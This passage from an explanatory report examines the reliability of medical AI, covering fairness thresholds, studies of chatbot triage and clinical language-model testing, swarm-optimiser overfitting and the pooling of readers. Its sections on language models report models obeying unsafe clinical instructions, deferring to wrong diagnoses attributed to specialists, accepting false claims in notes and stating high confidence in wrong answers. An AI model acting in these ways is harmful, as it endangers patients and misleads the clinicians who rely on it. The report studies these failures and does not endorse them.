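Setting a separate threshold for each group is the simplest way to equalise rates of missed disease, and it needs no retraining. It makes most sense when the gap comes from differences in how common the disease is and missed disease is the main harm, as in a tool that sorts a queue. However, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that thresholds for small groups would be imprecise, that each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds, and that patients don't always report their race consistently. The software would also have to know each patient's group.

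Coots and colleagues object that making error rates equal can lead to worse decisions for individuals. Their example is CT screening for lung cancer, where experts recommend scanning people whose estimated risk is above 2%. They treat this as the point where a scan's expected benefit equals its harms and costs. At that threshold, the tool misses 44% of Hispanic patients with lung cancer, 28% of Asian, 13% of White and 10% of Black patients. Lowering or raising each group's miss rate to about 15% would require thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic, 1.3% for Asian, 2.1% for White and 2.3% for Black patients. Doctors would then scan some Hispanic and Asian people who could expect more harm than benefit, and turn away Black people with a risk of 2.2% who could expect to benefit.

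This argument is strong when 2% is the right threshold and the risk estimates are accurate for everyone. It fails if the label undercounts illness in one group, because an estimated risk of 2% then means a higher actual risk for that group. It also applies less directly where places are limited and helping one patient means refusing another.

Separate models could learn how disease differs between groups, but each would have fewer training examples. Developers more often use one model and include race as an input. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues found that a model without race underestimated the risk of Asian patients and overestimated that of White patients. Adding race improved the estimates considerably but changed the screening recommendation for only 6% of people. Most of those people were close to the risk threshold for screening, where screening makes little difference either way,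 so the estimated overall benefit rose by only 0.2%. That estimate leaves out any harm from encouraging doctors to treat race as a biological category.

A better measurement can sometimes replace race as an input. Older equations for kidney function gave higher estimates for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients, and critics argued that this made Black patients appear healthier than they were. Many hospitals dropped the race adjustment in response, but this typically made the estimates too low for Black patients and risked unnecessary treatment. A later equation uses cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and is approximately calibrated for Black and non-Black patients without using race.

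## How reliable are language models on clinical questions?

Most models in the previous sections score patients for one disease. A language model will answer almost any medical question in ordinary words, which makes it useful but hard to test. Medical exams are a convenient measure because they already provide thousands of questions with agreed answers.

An exam question about the man with the cough might list his age, three days of fever, crackling sounds in his left lung and penicillin allergy, followed by four antibiotics to choose from. The question writer has already supplied the examination findings, selected the relevant facts and narrowed the treatments to four. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and the wording of the options can also hint at the answer, as it did in the image quizzes. At home, the man might type only that he is tired and has a cough that won't go away. The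 model then has to prompt him about fever and breathlessness, and he has to answer accurately and act on the advice.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, patients supply those facts 60% of the time, and they follow correct advice 75% of the time. If all three steps have to succeed, about 43% of patients end up doing the right thing. An exam would measure only the first of these three rates.

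### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of fictional medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants either to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

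The models could name the conditions, so most of that knowledge was lost in their conversations with participants. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the chatbots' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But a model that already names the condition 95% of the time has little to gain from more medical knowledge. A newer model would have to be better at getting the relevant facts from users and giving clear advice. The participants were also not ill, and a person in pain may describe symptoms better or worse than someone working from a script.

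About a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask it a health question each week, according to OpenAI figures in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care. At the time of the test, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

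The researchers wrote 30 fictional scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They entered each of the 60 versions 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each of the resulting 960 answers had to be one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

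Three physicians judged that half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency. On these, 93.0% of ChatGPT Health's answers were right for semi-urgent patients and 76.9% for urgent ones, but only 35.2% for patients who could stay at home and 48.4% for emergencies. Most of the wrong answers for patients who could stay at home recommended an unnecessary appointment. In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital at once.

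This is the 52% failure rate that many news reports quoted. It is based on 64 answers to only four vignettes, which covered two conditions: asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including those answers would reduce the failure rate to 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the rate at which the product misses emergencies in general.

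In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation of its answer mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted this because he could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health seems to do well when an emergency is obvious and badly when the patient is getting worse but still looks fairly well.

Extra information sometimes made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health referred every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department when given only their symptoms, but did not in 5 of 16 answers when laboratory results showed that the condition was still mild. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 answers without test results. It showed the banner in none of the 16 answers with normal blood test results, although such results are no evidence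 that a suicidal patient is safe.

Comments from friends and family mattered less than the study's summary suggests. In borderline cases, they increased the share of answers that changed, from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

### A dispute about the test, and newer models

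The prompt in this study told ChatGPT Health to pick one letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that people don't use chatbots this way. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the version of each vignette with a white male patient, no comment from a friend and no obstacle to care.

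The table shows how many answers recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. The last two columns are for messages rewritten in a patient's own style.

| | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, reply in prose | Newer models, reply by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
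| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 to 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The prose column has ranges because two language models each converted every answer into a letter, and their results sometimes differed. Both models were also among the six being tested, which is a weakness, although a physician checked a sample of the conversions.

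All of the prose answers graded as errors recommended care within 24–48 hours, and most were conditional plans. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The graders counted this as the less urgent level. A patient who followed the plan would probably be safe, so the 50% figure overstates the danger. Still, Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models' advice may have changed along with the format, and the study design cannot fully separate the two effects.

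Answering in prose can also raise the score. On another asthma case, which the team generated with language models under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers by letter and in all 25 in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 25 answers by letter and in all 25 in prose, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers blamed the format rather than the models for the errors, but they narrowed that claim after the larger test, in which prose answers did slightly worse overall.

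Much of the disagreement is about whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department. He had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. Ramaswamy and colleagues, three of whom set the correct levels from published guidelines, think no experienced clinician would delay his care. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't consider the emergency department the only defensible choice. If that physician is right, only the ketoacidosis case counts, and ChatGPT Health failed in 5 of 32 answers, or 16%. Emergency care is easier to justify in the version with findings, because his raised carbon dioxide supports it. The symptoms-only version omits that evidence but has the same correct answer.

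The newer models handled the asthma case with findings much better under the original prompt. Over all 60 vignettes, however, they scored 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. The team didn't have access to ChatGPT Health in their region, so their results don't show whether the product has improved.

Neither study let the patient reply. In the re-test, 37% of prose answers asked the patient a question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would like a test with scripted patient replies, so that researchers could score the advice at the end of the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results in real use than in their test, because people tend to leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice.

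### False claims in clinical notes

These vignettes were all accurate, but real records contain mistakes, and a clinician who asks a model to summarise a note may pass them on to the next clinician. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested this by putting fabricated medical information into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. The researchers used 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, some general and some trained for medicine, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

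Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the language models tested accepted false medical information about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time when it appeared in discharge notes. They were less likely to accept claims from Reddit. Trusting discharge notes more than Reddit is generally sensible, and doctors also assume that most of a colleague's note is true. It becomes dangerous when the style of a claim affects a model's answer more than its content does.

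Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with some exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The study appeared at the start of 2026, so the models it tested are older than today's best, which may do better than the study's average. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's researchers, calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a model presents them as fact.

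A warning in the prompt helps somewhat. In an earlier experiment, researchers put made-up medical terms into questions, and GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, elaborated on them as if they were real in 53% of cases. Adding one line cautioning that the input might contain inaccuracies reduced this to 23%, according to Medical Economics (2025).

Language models are more likely to accept a false claim when it is attributed to an expert. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a test of five recent models on dental and jaw cases. Suggesting a wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy of all five. When the prompt attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist, average accuracy fell to 35.5%. Although Gemini was the most accurate model without any suggestion, it had one of the largest drops in accuracy.

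### Unsafe instructions

A model may also get an instruction that would harm the patient. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models multiple-choice cases of this kind in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*. In one case, the patient's record listed blood tests due within a week of discharge, and the model was told to skip them to reduce the workload. Two of the four answer options were to comply in some way, and the other two were to keep to safe practice or ask for guidance. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility.

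The models chose a harmful option in 16.6% of answers, and in 10.1% when the prompt included a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe. Market Business News, reporting on the version published in *Communications Medicine*, says the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. It describes all the models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, but the preprint includes proprietary ones.

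The experiment produced more than 10 million answers from only 601 cases. Of these cases, 501 were variations on 50 fictional templates, and the other 100 combined real discharge recommendations with an invented request to ignore them. For the fictional cases, 10.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 46.6% for those based on real notes. The overall average of 16.6% is closer to the fictional cases' rate because they made up five-sixths of the total. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 29%.

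Pressure from a superior appears to have added little to the models' failures, although Omar and colleagues emphasise obedience to authority. Without a reminder, the models chose a harmful option in 14.3% of answers when there was no pressure and 16.0% when a superior gave the order, so most of the failures came from the unsafe request itself.

The reminder also made the test easier, because it advised escalating and one of the safe options was often to escalate. With the reminder, the models still chose a harmful option in 24.5% of the cases based on real notes. Every case contained an unsafe request, so the study couldn't measure how often a reminder makes a model flag a reasonable one. A hospital would need to know that, because staff may start to ignore a tool that flags too many requests. The researchers didn't give the cases to clinicians for comparison.

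### Different answers to the same question

A language model may give different answers to the same clinical question, whereas the networks that score X-rays normally return the same number for the same film. The model produces text one piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different choice early in the answer can lead to a different recommendation.

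In the study of unsafe instructions, the researchers submitted every prompt ten times. According to Market Business News, all ten answers were in the same category in 80.4% of the sets of ten, and some of the other sets included both safe and harmful choices. Consistent answers can still be unsafe, because a model can choose the harmful option all ten times.

Ten runs may also be too few to find a problem. A model that gives the harmful answer 5% of the time in a particular case has about a 60% chance of giving ten safe answers in a row. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

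Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 960 prompts only once, so some of the differences they found may be random. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, for example, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough for 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the researchers found no significant effect of race overall.

Language models can report high confidence in wrong answers, so asking them how sure they are doesn't reliably reveal their errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 fictional psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. In the dental study, when models were given a specialist's wrong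 diagnosis, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 41 percentage points.

### Comparisons with doctors and results from real clinics

Language models have also done well in several tests. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's health advice service. On fictional cases, both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye. Five cases are too few to establish that a chatbot is safe, because one that missed a third of emergencies would still recognise all five about 13% of the time. Both chatbots also overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, which the NHS checker classified correctly.

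The first version of NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, tested 31 models on 100 real primary care consultations across ten specialties. The best models scored higher on safety than generalist physicians. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that these models still made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and that the worst made more than 40. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Patients can't easily notice an omission, because all the advice they do receive may be correct.

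The NOHARM result is good evidence that the best models can match a generalist's written advice when someone else has described the case. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* notes that doctors also have to examine patients and judge their circumstances, and warns that passing an exam is not a reliable measure of clinical performance. It also reports higher safety scores when several models check one another.

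Chatbots make serious mistakes on narrower questions too. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* covers 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Reviewers considered 28 of them (9.3%) unsafe or potentially unsafe, including six with major safety problems. The rate ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, but there were too few unsafe answers to establish that any chatbot was safer than another.

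Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs from cases in which the software had raised a serious alert, and rated about 92% as safe and 4% as unsafe to some degree. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers nearly 1,500 real consultations in African primary care. About 99% of the model's answers agreed with local guidelines, but reviewers found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8%, and 2.5% raised a major safety concern. Many of the potentially harmful answers must also have counted as agreeing with the guidelines, so agreement alone is a poor measure of safety. At these rates, a clinic using the model for 40 patients a day would get about three potentially harmful answers, one of them with a major safety concern.

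## Do swarm optimisers make a diagnostic model more reliable?

Like other tuning methods, a swarm optimiser can improve a diagnostic model by finding better settings or inputs. But few of the studies below compare it with a simpler search, and trying many combinations can make a model look more accurate than it is.

### How the particles move

In particle swarm optimisation, each particle has a position x, which holds its current settings, and a velocity v, which is how far the settings will move next. At every step the program updates both:

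v = wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x = x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found so far, and g is the best that any particle has found. The inertia w controls how much of the last movement carries over, while c₁ and c₂ control how strongly p and g attract the particle. The program draws new random values between 0 and 1 for r₁ and r₂ for each update, so the particles don't all follow the same path.

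Suppose a particle represents a network with 10 layers, and its last move added 2. Its best score came with 8 layers, and the swarm's best came with 4. If w is 0.72, c₁ and c₂ are 1.49, and both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is 1.44 − 1.49 − 4.47 = −4.52. The particle moves to 5.48, so the program trains a network with 5 layers and scores it. If the score is the swarm's best yet, 5.48 becomes the new g and attracts all the other particles.

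The method is useful because it doesn't need a formula for how the score depends on the settings, and no such formula is known. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best combination. If one particle finds a fairly good position early, the rest may gather there and miss a better one.

### Choosing which features to keep

A feature is one input to the model, such as age or the activity of a gene. Dropping uninformative features can help a model that has few patients to learn from, and may save the hospital some tests. But 30 features have more than a billion possible subsets, which is too many to try.

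In the binary version of the algorithm, a particle's position is a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature, and a 1 means the model uses that feature. *AI-Driven Tumor Characterization and Histological Subtype Classification in Lung Cancer* describes this encoding for features taken from CT scans. Because each entry must be 0 or 1, the algorithm can't simply add the velocity to it. Instead, it usually converts each velocity v into the probability that the new entry is 1, using 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and then draws the entry at random. A velocity of 2 gives the feature an 88% chance of inclusion, and a velocity of −2 gives it 12%.

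The score that guides the search is called the fitness. A typical formula is

fitness = α × error + (1 − α) × (features kept ÷ all features),

where lower is better and α is often 0.99. Suppose there are 50 features. A model that keeps 40 of them and is wrong for 10% of patients has a fitness of 0.107. One that keeps 10 and is wrong for 10.5% has a fitness of 0.106, so the search prefers it. Whether half a percentage point of error is worth 30 fewer measurements is a clinical question, but the developer answers it by choosing α. This formula also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

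In *Multiresolution analysis for COVID-19 diagnosis from chest CT images*, particle swarm optimisation reduced 66 image features to 24. Filters and embedded methods are simpler ways to select features. A filter scores each feature separately, for example by how much its average differs between sick and healthy patients. An embedded method drops features as part of training. A swarm optimiser is a wrapper, which trains and tests a model on every subset it considers. This is slower, but it can find features that are useful only in combination.

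*Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies*, a systematic review, recorded which of these three techniques each study used, but not which search method each wrapper used, so it can't show whether swarms do better than simpler searches.

### From a table of patients to an AUC of 0.88

*Predictive effect of postoperative recovery in general anesthesia patients using interpretable models* (Hua, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1,128 surgical patients from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. There were about 20 measurements for each patient, such as age, blood tests and the length of the operation. The label was "poor recovery" for the 478 patients who reached the recovery unit too cold, took more than 30 minutes to wake, or stayed in the unit for more than two hours.

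First, the researchers used LASSO, an embedded method that shrinks the weights of weak features to zero, to reduce the measurements to seven. They then set aside 226 patients for testing and used the other 902 for training. A swarm optimiser modelled on the bitterling fish searched for the best settings for four kinds of model. It scored each candidate by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the training patients into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The optimiser could also drop features, but the final model used all seven.

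The best model was an ensemble of decision trees, with an AUC of 0.927 on the training patients and 0.881 on the test patients. The same kind of model without the swarm's tuning scored 0.800 on the test patients. The published percentages imply that the tuned model found 70 of 95 poor recoveries with 16 false alarms, while the untuned one found 57 with 22. The gain is useful and probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the comparison was only with an untuned model, so a simpler search might have done just as well.

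Hua and colleagues then tested the tuned model on 528 patients from an affiliated hospital, where its AUC was 0.838, a modest fall of about 0.04. This test is better evidence than most such studies offer. However, they didn't test the untuned model on those patients, so nobody knows whether swarm tuning still gave an advantage there. They also didn't report calibration for those patients.

LASSO selected the features using all 1,128 patients, including the 226 later used for testing. The resulting bias is probably small, since there were only about 20 features to choose from and so many patients, and it can't have affected the results on the 528 outside patients. A more practical problem is that the two most important features were the lengths of the operation and of the anaesthesia. Hua and colleagues recommend the tool for assessing risk before surgery, when a doctor could only estimate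 both.

### How a search finds patterns in noise

If 1,000 feature subsets have nothing to do with a disease, a model built on any of them is guessing. Tested on 40 patients, 20 sick and 20 well, it gets about 20 right, give or take 3. Each model has about a 0.11% chance of getting 30 or more right, but with 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does is about two in three. The best model will therefore score about 75% on these patients and 50% on new ones.

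More patients reduce the problem. With 400 patients instead of 40, the best of 1,000 guessers would score only about 58%. These figures don't apply exactly to a swarm, because its candidates move towards one another and so aren't independent. But a swarm is designed to find high scores, including those due to luck.

Choosing the best of many models can make useless ones look slightly informative. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, showed this with real gene measurements. They shuffled the diagnoses so that genes could predict them only by luck, then tried 124 variants of standard methods. When they kept only the best variant, its typical error was 31% on a colon cancer dataset and 41% on a prostate cancer dataset. Always giving the more common answer would have been wrong about 35% and 49% of the time. Most swarm optimisers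 test far more than 124 variants.

A more serious error is to choose the features using all the patients before cross-validation, which then tests only the later steps. With 40 patients and 2,000 genes unrelated to the diagnosis, the best gene will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the diagnosis by chance. If the developer selects that gene using all 40 patients and then cross-validates, the gene will appear to predict the diagnosis in every test part, because the developer used those patients' diagnoses to select it.

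Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined claims that a few genes could classify tumours with almost no error. The original researchers had selected the genes and measured the error on the same samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples, the error was no longer zero.

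*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification*, published four years after this warning, lists many studies that still made the mistake. It also describes a milder version, in which researchers search for gene sets using only the training patients but then use the validation patients to choose among those sets. The score on those validation patients is then too optimistic.

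### Small datasets and unstable choices

In *An improved mountain gazelle optimizer based on chaotic map and spiral disturbance*, Li, Geng and Sheng (2024) compared their optimiser with eight other algorithms, including particle swarm optimisation, on 16 public medical datasets. Their optimiser had the lowest average error, or tied for the lowest, on 10 of them. The table gives its averages over 20 runs on four of the cancer datasets.

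| | Samples | Genes | Error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 62 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 79% |
| Leukaemia | 72 | 7,129 | 0% | 88% |
| Lymphoma | 77 | 5,469 | 0% | 92% |
| Prostate | 102 | 12,600 | 0% | 100% |

A model that makes no errors must have a sensitivity of 100%, so the error and sensitivity columns can't describe the same samples. Li and colleagues don't explain how they divided the data. They most likely measured the error on samples that guided the search and the sensitivity on a few that didn't. If so, the gap between the columns partly reflects overfitting.

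The leukaemia results also cast doubt on the need for a search. One rival algorithm kept all 7,129 genes in every run and made no errors. Seven of the nine algorithms made no errors on this dataset, so it is too easy to show which of them is best.

On a Parkinson's disease dataset, three of the algorithms compared with the gazelle algorithm kept all 754 features in every run. With the same features and the same type of classifier, they should have had the same error, but their errors were 24.0%, 26.5% and 27.3%. Something other than feature selection, perhaps a different division of the patients, must have caused the difference. Gaps of up to three points on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one algorithm selects features better than another. The gazelle algorithm's error was 19.4% with about 15 features, 4.6 points below the lowest of the three, which may be a real improvement.

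Ten of the 14 earlier medical studies that Li and colleagues list used datasets from UCI, a public repository. Sharing data makes results easier to compare. But when many teams try algorithms on the same few dozen patients and publish the ones that score best, the published scores can be high by chance, just as the best of 1,000 guessers can score well by luck.

The choice of features can also change from run to run. On the colon data, the gazelle algorithm kept 334 genes on average, with a standard deviation of 392, and in one run it kept only 41. The choice differs between methods too. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* notes that one team derived a signature of 50 genes from a leukaemia dataset and another derived one of 8 from the same data.

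Some disagreement between runs is harmless. If two genes rise and fall together, the model can use either, and the search may pick between them by chance. The predictions could then be stable even if the list of genes changes. But a doctor shouldn't read such a list as the set of genes that matter in the disease, and a company shouldn't design a test around the list from one run.

Stable feature selection isn't enough to make a model reliable either. In *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, two methods chose genes more consistently than random selection did but produced less accurate models. They kept picking genes with a few extreme values, which had little to do with the diagnosis.

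### Are the animal algorithms new?

Besides gazelles and bitterlings, there are algorithms named after wolves, whales, bats, cuckoos and vultures. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, complained of a "tsunami" of supposedly novel methods based on metaphors, from insects to musicians playing together. A metaheuristic is a general search method, such as particle swarm optimisation. Critics mainly object that the new vocabulary hides old methods. It also makes papers harder to compare, because readers first have to translate terms like "herd" and "territory" back into mathematics.

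Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) examined the popular cuckoo search algorithm. Among other things, they tested whether the metaphor of cuckoos laying eggs in other birds' nests contributes any useful concept. They concluded that the algorithm brings no new ideas to optimisation.

The two medical papers above give some support to this criticism. One of the gazelle algorithm's four kinds of movement is "migration to search for food". Its formula is (upper limit − lower limit) × r + lower limit, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so it picks a random point between the two limits. Another formula, a spiral, comes from the whale algorithm.

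Hua and colleagues variously call their method bitterling fish optimisation, binary fish swarm optimisation and, in their summary, a combination of bacterial foraging and particle swarms. The steps they describe are those of a genetic algorithm, a method from the 1970s in which the fittest candidates exchange parts and mutate. Another team would have trouble knowing which algorithm to reproduce.

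Defenders of new algorithms often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, as Li and colleagues do, but it doesn't identify the problems on which the gazelle algorithm would help. Roughly, it proves that no search algorithm is better than the others on average over all possible problems. A new one might therefore be the best for some of them, but so might random search, and it takes evidence to find out which problems those are. On 23 mathematical test functions, the improved gazelle algorithm was significantly better than the original on 10, no different on 6 and worse on 7.

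A better reply to the critics is that a hospital doesn't need a novel algorithm. If a renamed genetic algorithm finds good settings, patients benefit just as much. The critics don't reject every metaphor, and one of them, Dorigo, introduced ant colony optimisation. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo argue in a more recent comment, *Beyond metaphors*, that designing algorithms by hand from metaphors is outdated and that the field should automate the work. For medicine, the lack of novelty matters less than the weak comparisons that often come with it.

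### A more careful medical test

In *Leakage-Controlled and Survey-Weighted Machine Learning for Neonatal Mortality Risk Prediction*, Mukherjee, Khan and Ali (2026) measured what particle swarm optimisation added to a model under much stricter conditions. They used survey records of 33,338 children from three Indian states, 1,092 of whom had died within 28 days of birth. A swarm of 12 particles searched for the best features over 12 steps, with a penalty for keeping too many. The researchers reran the search inside each training fold, so it never used the children they tested the model on. They also kept siblings in the same fold, since children from one household share many characteristics.

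Because deaths were rare, the main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Guessing would score about 0.03, the share of children who died. Logistic regression scored 0.151 with all the features and 0.161 with those the swarm selected. The confidence interval for the difference included zero, so the gain may be due to chance.

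Other choices mattered more. Replacing logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees raised the score to 0.189, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Timing mattered most, as a model limited to what is known before birth scored 0.081, compared with 0.184 once information from the delivery was available. Searching over the earlier features could not supply the birth weight, which had not yet been measured.

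This doesn't prove that swarm optimisation is useless. Mukherjee and colleagues used a small swarm, measured its separate contribution only for logistic regression, and didn't compare it with a random search. With data on more than 26,000 children, there was also little need to drop features. A swarm might help more with thousands of genes and few patients, although overfitting is also worst in those conditions.

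### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test starts with nested validation. Researchers set aside one part of the patients in an outer loop, then run the entire search on the rest in an inner loop, using a separate cross-validation to score the candidates. They test the winner once on the part they set aside, and repeat the process for each part. Every step that uses the diagnoses, including a preliminary filter or LASSO, has to happen inside the outer loop. Hua and colleagues propose this design for future work, with ten outer parts and five inner ones.

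Studies should also compare the swarm with random search, which draws combinations of settings from the same ranges and keeps the best. Random search is a strong baseline because if 5% of all combinations are good enough, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one good one. Good subsets chosen from thousands of genes may be much rarer than that, so a swarm is more likely to improve on random search there.

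For a fair comparison, both searches must train and score the same number of models, which equal numbers of steps don't guarantee. Li and colleagues gave every algorithm 30 candidates and 100 steps, but according to their pseudocode, the gazelle algorithm scores five new positions per candidate at each step. It therefore scores about 15,000 positions in a run, compared with 3,000 for standard particle swarm optimisation.

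Since both searches depend on random numbers, researchers should repeat each one, perhaps 20 times, and report the spread of scores and how much the chosen features overlap. Reporting only the best run would bring back the original problem. As a further check that takes little work, they can shuffle the diagnoses and run everything again. If the average AUC is then clearly above 0.5, information is leaking somewhere.

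The computation can take a long time. With 3,000 candidates, five inner parts, ten outer parts and 20 repeats, 3 million models have to be trained. At a tenth of a second each, that takes about three and a half days, which is feasible for a table of blood tests. For an image network that needs an hour of training, it would take more than 300 years. Developers of such networks have to use far fewer candidates and a single untouched test set, which makes it harder for them to tell whether a better result came from the search method or from chance.

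Finally, the researchers should freeze both models and test them on patients from elsewhere. This is possible even for unusual measurements. *RNA profiling of blood platelets noninvasively differentiates colorectal cancer from healthy donors* used an outside group of 101 people to test a model whose features a binary particle swarm had selected. Nested validation can't replace this step, because a shortcut such as a marker in the corner of the film improves fitness in every fold from the same hospital, so a swarm optimiser will tend to keep it.

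## Does pooling the judgement of several readers remove the errors?

A hospital can combine several readings of an X-ray, from doctors, neural networks or language models, rather than rely on one. Pooling corrects a mistake only if enough of the other readers avoid it. Doctors looking at the same faint shadow may all misread it, just as the networks in an ensemble may.

### Why averaging helps only where errors differ

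Suppose n readers each estimate the chance that the man with the cough has pneumonia, and the hospital takes the mean. If s² is the variance of one reader's error and r is the correlation between any two readers' errors, the variance of the mean's error is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

If each of n readers makes an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Taking the mean divides this total by n², which gives s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so extra readers can't reduce the variance below rs².

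If each reader is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the mean of seven readers is typically off by 7.6 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the mean of seven is typically off by about 15 points, and the mean of a thousand is still off by about 14. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the readers share, such as overestimating every risk by 10 points.

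Majority votes also help less when readers make the same mistakes. If seven readers each read 75% of films correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is correct on about 93% of films. If they all misread the same films, the majority is correct on only 75%, the same as a single reader.

### The human swarm and the 2019 Stanford study

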